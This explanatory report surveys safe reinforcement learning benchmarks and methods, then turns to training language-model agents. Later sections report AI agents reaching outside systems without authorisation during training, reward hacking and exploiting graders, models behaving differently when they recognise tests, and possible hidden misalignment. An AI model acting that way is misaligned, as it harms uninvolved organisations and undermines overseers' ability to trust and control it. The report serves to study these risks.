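OpenAI introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in 2019. Ji and colleagues have since maintained and extended it as Safety Gymnasium. In its navigation tasks, a simple vehicle called Point or a two-wheel-drive one called Car must reach goals, push a box, press buttons or drive in a circle while avoiding hazards. Higher levels contain more hazards. In the velocity tasks, simulated animals and humanoids must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. A robot incurs a cost when it breaks a rule, and researchers usually limit the expected total to 25 per episode.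 If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this allows an average of 25 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) compares four agents that navigate by camera images. DreamerV3 learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on simulated runs in that model, with no safety constraint. The second agent adds an augmented Lagrangian to DreamerV3. AMBS, an earlier shield, checks actions by simulating ahead in the learned model. DEEP-RECREG, the new shield, simulates each proposed action followed by a learned backup policy, and lets the backup policy act if the estimated risk exceeds 1%. The table gives the average return, with the violation rate in brackets.

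| Method | PointGoal1 | PointGoal2 | CarGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, unconstrained | 22.2 (0.056) | 20.6 (0.188) | 17.4 (0.084) |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 19.1 (0.011) | 12.7 (0.034) | 11.2 (0.044) |
| AMBS | 16.7 (0.004) | 6.4 (0.013) | 7.3 (0.006) |
| DEEP-RECREG | 17.3 (0.005) | 7.9 (0.021) | 7.6 (0.004) |

AMBS had about 93% fewer violations than the unconstrained agent in all three tasks, but the loss of return varied widely, from 25% in PointGoal1 to 58% in CarGoal1 and 69% in PointGoal2.

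Even AMBS's 25% loss in PointGoal1 is uncertain, because its return had a standard error of 2.58 over five runs. That gives a 95% interval of about 9.5 to 23.9, which includes the unconstrained agent's 22.2. DEEP-RECREG's return varied much less between runs, so its 22% loss is better established.

### Safe agents that do worse than a parked robot

Wagner and colleagues set the cost limit to zero and compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. They trained each method five times for 20 million steps. For each policy, they measured the share of episodes without a violation and a "safe reward" that counts episodes with a violation as zero. The table shows results for three of the tasks. C-TRPO is a variant of CPO, PPO-Lag is the same kind of method as PPOLag, and FOCOPS is a simpler method that also limits how far each update can change the policy.

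| Method | Point Goal, level 2 | Car Push, level 2 | Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68%, reward 1.6 | 71%, reward 0.38 | 100%, reward 860 |
| CPO | 86%, reward −1.3 | 93%, reward −1.3 | 100%, reward 880 |
| C-TRPO | 88%, reward −2.2 | 88%, reward −1.2 | 100%, reward 4.2 |
| FOCOPS | 34%, reward 2.2 | 72%, reward 0.05 | 100%, reward 970 |
| PPO-Lag | 47%, reward 1.3 | 65%, reward −0.13 | 58%, reward 510 |

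On the four harder tasks (Goal and Push with each vehicle), no method avoided violations in more than 93% of episodes, and the safest method on each task had a negative reward.

Safety does not require a negative reward in these tasks. They reward progress towards the goal, so a robot that never moves scores about zero, and it causes no violations if it starts outside a hazard. CPO therefore did worse than such a robot on both reward and safety. Wagner and colleagues found that CPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the direction that would increase reward, or pointed away from it. They attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and noisy estimates, which affect all the methods.

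Relaxing the limit to 15 did not help much either. The other methods became clearly less safe on all the tasks, while earning not much more reward on the easier ones and somewhat more on the harder ones.

### Different rewards under the same limit

If several methods respect the same limit in the same task, differences in their rewards cannot come from the conflict between goals. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, provide such a comparison. Their method changes how strongly training corrects a violation. Suppose the expected cost exceeds the limit by $g$, and $\lVert\nabla g\rVert$ is how fast the cost changes as the policy's parameters change. The shortest way back to the limit then has length $g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$. For an excess of 5, this is 0.25 if the cost changes by 20 per unit, but 2.5 if it changes by only 2. While the cost is above the limit, CSPO therefore uses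 the multiplier

$$\lambda+\frac{\alpha\,g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2},$$

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. This acts at once, before λ has had time to rise, and it avoids overshooting where the cost is very sensitive.

Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO and 11 other methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. On all four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limit. In PointButton, its return was 10.2 at a cost of 24.4, compared with 9.1 at a cost of 24.1 for PPO-Lag. The PID version of the multiplier method earned only 1.4 at a cost of 24.0, which is 86% less than CSPO earned within the same limit.

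CSPO did not always earn the most reward. In HalfCheetah, a running task, it earned 2,008 while FOCOPS earned 2,871, and both stayed within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues used different values of α for navigation and running, which may have helped their method. Their comparison had no unconstrained agent, so it can't show the total reward lost to safety, only how much some methods lose unnecessarily.

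### Separating conflict from poor training

CRAX does include an unconstrained agent, PPO. Tomilin and colleagues trained it and seven safety methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each result comes from ten runs of 500 million steps, and the limit is again 25. The table compares unconstrained PPO with the best safety method that stayed within the limit.

| Task | Reward at level 1 | Reward at level 3 |
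|---|---|---|
| Point Goal: reach goals among hazards | −6% | +118% |
| Point Push: push a block to a goal | 0% | −18% |
| Point Circle: drive in a circle inside a boundary | −10% | −55% |
| Reacher Reach: move an arm past hazards | −14% | −39% |
| Spider Lift: walk with some feet off the ground | −1% | −99% |
| Humanoid Velocity: run under a speed limit | −55% | −65% |
| Humanoid Height: move forward under a low ceiling | −7% | −29% |
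| Walker Pathway: step around hazards | +11% | −61% |

No safety method was best on every task. PPOLag stayed within the limit most often, in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but had the highest safe reward in only two.

Safety and task performance conflict most clearly in Humanoid Velocity, where the robot earns reward by moving forward quickly. In Point Goal, by contrast, avoiding hazards takes only short detours. In one recorded episode at level 1, unconstrained PPO cut through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent went around most of them and reached 31.

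The 118% gain in Point Goal is consistent with the inequality at the start, because PPO finished far below the best unconstrained policy. The constraint is probably not the only reason for the difference, since PPOSauté, a version of *Saute RL*, earned about twice PPO's reward in this task while exceeding the limit more than sevenfold.

The safety limit also doesn't explain some of the lost reward. At level 1 of Humanoid Height, unconstrained PPO already stayed within the limit, yet PPOLag earned 47% less reward than PPO. Spider Lift at level 3, where the robot has to keep four of its six feet off the ground, is harder to interpret. Two of the seven safety methods earned slightly more than PPO but exceeded four times the limit. The other five stayed below a tenth of the limit but earned almost nothing. Those five may have stopped searching for a workable gait too early, or the robot may be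 unable to walk that way.

Better tuning can recover much of the reward that a safety constraint appears to sacrifice. With its original settings, PPOLag earned 59% less reward than unconstrained PPO in Point Push at level 1. Tomilin and colleagues then reduced a setting that limits how much each PPO update can change the action probabilities. In three shorter runs, this raised PPOLag's reward from 25 to 81, while its safety cost stayed at about 25. Unconstrained PPO had earned 65, with a safety cost of 228. A tuned version of PPO might earn even more than 81, so the amount of reward lost to the constraint remains unknown.

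Exploration seems to explain part of the shortfall. In the same task, PPOLag earned only 5 without a bonus for random actions, but 70 with a large bonus, again at a cost of about 25. FOCOPS did worse with the large bonus, so more randomness does not always help.

Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments on small environments help isolate how much reward an agent loses because of uncertainty about its environment. They gave one version of their shield the true transition probabilities, while another had to estimate them. In a grid world, the reward was 26.3 with the true probabilities and 23.2 with the estimates, a 12% drop, with almost the same safety. In a small Pac-Man game, the reward fell by 94%, from 0.995 to 0.063. Reduced exploration probably contributed to that loss along with conservatism, because a shield that blocks too much also prevents the agent from collecting the data it needs.

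### A ratio of safety gained to reward lost

Dividing the percentage reduction in violations by the percentage of return lost can summarise such results in a single number. In PointGoal1, AMBS reduces violations by 93% and loses 25% of the return, so its ratio is 3.8. The augmented Lagrangian reduces violations by 80% and loses 14%, so its ratio is 5.7.

The agent with almost three times as many violations has the higher ratio. The ratio has this weakness in general, because the frontier gets steeper as the limit falls. The first improvements in safety therefore reduce task performance the least, and methods that stop there get higher ratios.

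The ratio can also make a useful method look trivial. A robot that stays parked prevents every violation but loses all the return, so its ratio is 1. An agent that parks in a random share of episodes and runs the unconstrained policy in the rest also has a ratio of 1, whatever the share. AMBS's ratio in PointGoal2 is only 1.4, but it reduced violations by 93% while keeping 31% of the return. Parking often enough to get the same reduction would keep only 7%.

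The ratio also depends on where the reward scale starts. Adding 100 points to every PointGoal1 episode, whatever the agent did, would not change which policies are best, but it would reduce AMBS's reward loss from 25% to 4.5% and raise its ratio from 3.8 to about 21. The ratio is undefined if a safe agent loses no reward.

It is fairer to fix the limit first and then compare rewards only among the methods that meet it, as the CSPO experiments do. Repeating this for several limits shows the trade-off. Wagner and colleagues did something similar by varying the share of the possible cost reduction that SB-TRPO requires from 60% to 90%. The resulting policies lay close to a straight line, with safer policies earning less reward, so a designer could choose among them.

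### When constraints help the agent learn

A constraint can help the agent get closer to the frontier by ruling out actions that are both useless and dangerous, although it cannot raise the frontier itself. The shielded drone described earlier learned its task faster for this reason, and Castellano and colleagues' agent kept its regret finite by discarding unsafe machines.

Goodall and Belardinelli report a similar effect in *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. One safety rule required the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen and never be hit. DEEP-RECREG scored 3,140 under this rule, against 2,440 for unconstrained DreamerV3, and broke the rule slightly less often. The rule largely describes good play, which probably explains why it did not hurt the score. Under a second rule, which required the submarine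 to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, DEEP-RECREG scored 2,700 and had 86% fewer violations. Both increases in score could be due to chance, since the larger one is only about 1.4 times its standard error over five runs.

Newer methods can also improve reward and safety together. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with an earlier one, ProbShield, when both were given the transition probabilities. Their shield had higher reward and higher measured safety in three of four small environments. In one, it earned a reward of 26.3 with 99.7% of episodes safe, while ProbShield earned 19.0 with 98.5% safe. They attribute ProbShield's weaker results to its more complicated set of actions, which makes learning harder.

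Survival-based constraints work differently. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the value of all later rewards whenever the agent breaks a limit. For a violation of size $c$, the agent keeps a share

$$e^{-\lambda c}$$

of the current reward and of everything that follows, where λ here sets the severity of the reduction. With λ at 0.1, ten violations of size 1 leave later rewards at 37% of their value. The agent therefore has a reason to stay within its limits even without an adjustable multiplier.

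A simulated humanoid with 90 muscles learned to walk under limits on speed, ground forces, joint torques and muscle use. Its gait matched natural human walking about as well as the gait from an established method for this simulator. It reached its best match after 21 million training steps, against 90 million for the other method. The limits suit the task here because a natural gait avoids extreme forces. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the limits may not account for the whole reduction in training steps.

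This approach does not control the total cost. Once an accident has reduced later rewards to almost nothing, making the accident ten times worse hardly changes the objective. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the expected total cost can grow without bound while their measure of survival stays the same. The method suits limits that apply at each moment better than a limit on the total cost of a run.

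### How far simulator results carry over

The same method can perform very differently in two simulated versions of a task. In CRAX's Point Goal at level 1, PID control of the multiplier and the ordinary update earned almost the same reward, 34.0 and 34.3, both at a cost of 24.9. In the Safety Gymnasium version that Belouadah and colleagues used, PID control earned 6.4 and the ordinary update 21.8. FOCOPS earned the most in the CRAX version, at a cost just above the limit, but in the Safety Gymnasium version it earned a low reward at a cost of 31.

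The simulators may not be the main cause. Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in both, with nearly the same speed limit and ten runs in each. Both versions ended with a reward of about 3,000 and a cost near 25. However, CRAX's navigation tasks have more goals and denser hazards, and the two studies used different settings. The performance lost to safety therefore depends on the combination of task, method and settings, so a designer cannot assume that a loss measured in one study will hold for a new robot.

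Small numbers of runs add to the uncertainty. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times at level 1 and calculated how precise the averages would have been with fewer runs. The 95% interval extended about 22% of the average in each direction with five runs, and 40% with three. On two tasks, three runs happened to give similar results, which made the interval misleadingly narrow. The RECREG, SB-TRPO and CSPO benchmark results all use five runs, so a difference of 10% or 20% between two methods may be due to chance.

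Most CRAX results come from agents that receive exact readings of their own movement and of the distances to nearby objects, which real robots often lack. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced these readings with camera images, the agents earned less reward and had more difficulty staying within the limit. On five of the eight tasks, no method, including PPO without a constraint, learned anything useful from images.

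These comparisons also leave out harm during training. At level 1, Tomilin and colleagues tracked four safety methods throughout training. None exceeded the limit in Humanoid Height or Walker Pathway. P3O, which raises its penalty as long as the cost is above the limit, learned fastest on average. But in the tasks where violations occurred, it also exceeded the limit most, except in Point Circle. In Point Push and Point Circle, all four methods exceeded the limit noticeably before they learned to avoid the hazards. On a physical robot, the designer would have to include the damage from such violations in the comparison, or start from a known safe policy and accept slower learning.

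## Training language-model agents in open environments

A language model that can use a web browser or a command line can do damage while it trains, and may harm people who have nothing to do with the training. The model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers make the model an agent by letting it write commands in a fixed format. A separate program runs each command, such as a web search or a file edit, and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

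In a Markov decision process for a language-model agent, an action is the next token or, at a coarser scale, a whole command. The policy is the probability the network assigns to each possible next token, given all the text so far. The reward usually arrives once, at the end of an attempt, when an automatic test checks the result or a second model grades it.

One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. If attempt $i$ earns a reward of $r_i$, and the group has mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the attempt's advantage is

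$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts pass a test and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

All the actions in an attempt share one score. If an agent ran 300 commands in a successful attempt and the 40th deleted a stranger's file, training makes the deletion more likely too, unless the grader noticed it and lowered the reward. Training reinforces reward hacking in the same way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding ways to receive high rewards in training without achieving the intended outcome.

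### Why a live network is an unknown environment

Nobody can list the states of a live network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and the text an agent sees often omits facts about the network, such as whether a server has a backup or who else depends on a file. A trained language model starts with a lot of prior knowledge, including many accounts of what happens when someone deletes a database, but it can't determine from that knowledge whether a particular database is a disposable copy.

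Much of the harm also falls on outsiders, such as the owner of a website that an agent overloads. A cost enters training only if someone measures it, and the owner does not report the overload to the training program. The measured cost is then zero, so a method that adjusts the penalty multiplier according to measured cost would relax the penalty while the harm continued.

An agent with network access can take actions that cannot be undone. Most theory of learning from episodes assumes that the environment resets after each attempt. Developers can reset the agent's workspace, but they cannot recall a sent message or a published password. The network therefore contains traps, though sometimes the lasting harm falls on other people and not on the agent. Even rare accidents become likely over many attempts. If a policy takes an irreversible action in one attempt per million, five million independent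 attempts have a more than 99% chance of including at least one such action.

### What OpenAI gave up to restrict the environment

OpenAI says its models reached outside systems without authorisation during training and evaluation in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases involving Anthropic's own models.

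On August 18, OpenAI disclosed some of the delays and extra computing that its response had required. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, with large differences between workloads. On a fixed computing budget, that leaves the agent about 83% of the computing power it would otherwise have, so it can make about one-sixth fewer attempts.

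After a further incident, OpenAI paused training a second time, from September 20 to October 1, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The two pauses total about 25 days. By the time training resumed, OpenAI had removed live internet access for all its frontier models during training. It announced this policy on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment* and maintained it in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18.

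These figures measure how much time and computing power the precautions took, but not how much less capable the resulting models are. OpenAI has not quantified what it calls "great cost and delays to frontier research". Part of the burden came from rebuilding research systems, work that a developer who had started with stricter isolation would have done earlier and perhaps with less effort.

OpenAI disabled live internet access during training, which restricts the agent's actions without teaching it which ones are dangerous. A cost limit requires someone to recognise harm and measure it. Removing network access requires neither, because it blocks a whole class of actions, including harmless ones. It protects only as long as the agent cannot get around the restriction. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI considers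 complete isolation unfeasible at present, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections, and that it expects stronger models might find unknown weaknesses.

### What an agent cannot learn offline

OpenAI now trains its models on a stored copy of parts of the web, where they can still learn to browse, search and use applications. The company says live access isn't necessary for training or "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It also acknowledges that a live connection is useful for teaching web skills, as IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports.

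Training on recordings instead of live websites should work best for reading, because a stored page shows the agent what it would have seen on opening the real one, apart from any changes since it was saved. Actions that change something are harder to train this way, because a recording cannot show what would have happened if the agent had done something else. This is known as the coverage problem in offline reinforcement learning. Developers can build a simulated shop or mail server that responds to the agent's actions, but the agent then learns how the simulation responds, which may differ from how the real service responds.

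Some of the missing experience probably concerns safety. An agent that has never dealt with a live site has had little chance to notice that its requests are slowing the site down, or that a person has misunderstood its message. It can learn rules about such situations from text and simulated examples, but offline training can't show whether it will apply them on a real network.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that once a model leaves training, OpenAI employees can give it access to the wider internet, code and internal systems, and that OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring. If 5% of what a deployed agent does has no counterpart in the offline world, the testing bound for untested conditions implies that offline trials alone cannot rule out an overall failure rate of about 5%, however many trials the agent passes.

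OpenAI had already met a milder form of this problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and restored access in stages under closer monitoring. A safe exploration method extends its safe set in a similar way, but its safety depends on an assumed limit to how quickly conditions change, such as how fast the ground steepens ahead of a rover. Nobody has a comparable limit on how much worse an agent's behaviour can get when it receives one more permission.

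### Separate models for reward and cost

Constraints can also enter the training itself. Most language models learn from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. A single score mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, so a very helpful answer can make up for some harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge the two qualities separately and trained two models. The reward model $R$ scores helpfulness. The cost model $C$ is positive for answers that people consider harmful and negative for safe ones. Training then maximises

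$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le 0,$$

where $x$ is the question and $y$ the answer, using the multiplier method to enforce the limit. After three rounds on a small model, the share of harmful answers to the test questions fell from 53% to about 2.5%, and people also rated the answers as more helpful than before.

The limit applies to an average, and here costs can be negative, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. To see how far this can go, add the usual penalty, with weight β, for departing from the original model $\pi_0$. For a fixed multiplier λ, the best policy is then

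$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a harmful answer or a safe one. The harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the safe answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With β = 1, the multiplier rises to 0.5, where both answers score 1.5 and the trained model gives each half the time. The average cost is then exactly zero, so the model satisfies its constraint even though half of its answers are harmful.

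Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) address this offsetting in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* by counting only the positive part of the cost. In the example, the safe answer then has a cost of 0, and only a policy that never gives the harmful answer meets the limit, so the Slater constant is zero. No finite multiplier λ eliminates the harmful answer, although its probability falls from 1.8% at λ = 5 to 0.012% at λ = 10.

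A 0.012% chance of a harmful choice may be acceptable for a chatbot, but an agent that faces 1,000 such choices in one long task would make the harmful one at least once in about 11% of tasks. Any language model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible command some probability above zero. Training can make a command extremely unlikely, but a hard constraint requires something outside the network that blocks it.

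Tool use also makes harm harder for the cost model to detect. A person can judge an answer by reading it, but OpenAI observed that in a long task each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. A shield for a car avoids this problem because its set of safe states accounts for everything that could happen later. Judging commands one at a time, without such a set, does not protect against harmful sequences.

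### What safety training does to reasoning

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at unrelated tasks. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took models that had already learned to reason step by step and trained them further on safe responses to harmful questions. The models became safer but scored lower on reasoning tests. Their scores fell more when the training responses were short, fixed refusals than when the responses included reasoning.

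Other results from the same year show that most of this loss is avoidable. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on only 1,000 carefully selected examples that included reasoning about safety rules. Safety scores rose by an average of 40% across four tests, while reasoning scores fell by an average of 1.1% across five. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) kept the original network fixed and trained only a small addition to it, a technique called LoRA. They report that the models became safe without losing reasoning ability.

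We would expect this from the reward–cost frontier. An agent can solve equations and still refuse to help build a weapon, so the best policy within the limit should do as well at mathematics as the best policy without the limit.

These experiments are weaker evidence about agents, because they trained models on example answers and tested whether the models refused bad requests, not whether they used tools carefully. Safety is more likely to conflict with the measured reward when the model is an agent. For example, an agent might complete 60% of its tasks properly and pass the test on another 10% by exploiting the grader. Training that removes the exploits would lower its score from 70% to 60%, although the agent would do no less real work. Some of the apparent drop in agents' benchmark scores from safety training may come from removing such exploits.

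Safety and ability can also improve together. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember better also kept them aligned for longer. It did not report how large the effect was. OpenAI deliberately made its first safeguards for the long-running model conservative, and has since adjusted them to interrupt legitimate work less often.

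### Which formal results carry over

The two-environment argument also applies to language-model agents, because it does not depend on the number of states. If an agent sees the same text before a harmless deletion and a disastrous one, training cannot teach it to tell them apart at that moment, although the agent can learn to look for more information or ask first. The arithmetic of rare accidents applies to these agents too.

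If a model recognises a test and behaves differently, the testing bound no longer holds, because the trials don't represent real use. OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

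The theorem that an ideal multiplier exists applies to language-model agents only where its conditions hold, and it doesn't guarantee that a learned cost model measures the right harm. With $10^{5000}$ states, the bounds on data are meaningless as numbers and serve only as an analogy, though a tight limit should still require more data than a loose one.

The guarantees for shields and reachability analysis require a model of the environment, which nobody has for the internet. These methods are better suited to the boundary around a training system, where engineers can treat the agent as an opponent and check whether any sequence of commands would let it get out, without predicting its goals. But the engineers would need a complete model of the hardware and software that form the boundary. OpenAI describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as "an aspirational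 north star", and accepts that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

### How much of today's safety comes from limited ability

Without a proof, developers have to argue from evidence. Anthropic's August 2026 report does this for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. It argues first that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

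Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for the evaluation organisation METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, which they attributed mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. However, they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief. They judged the argument using only the company's internal version of the report and did not test the models separately.

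The distinction matters because the two kinds of evidence age differently. A catastrophe of this kind requires a model that is both able and disposed to cause it, so

$$\Pr(\text{able and disposed})\le\min\big(\Pr(\text{able}),\ \Pr(\text{disposed})\big).$$

If there is a 1% chance that a model is able to cause harm, the risk is at most 1%, even if we know nothing about its disposition. If the next model has a 60% chance of being able to, the risk could be as high as 60% by the same reasoning, so almost all the reassurance has to come from evidence about its disposition or from safeguards.

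Anthropic acknowledges in its report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk from AI that automates research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
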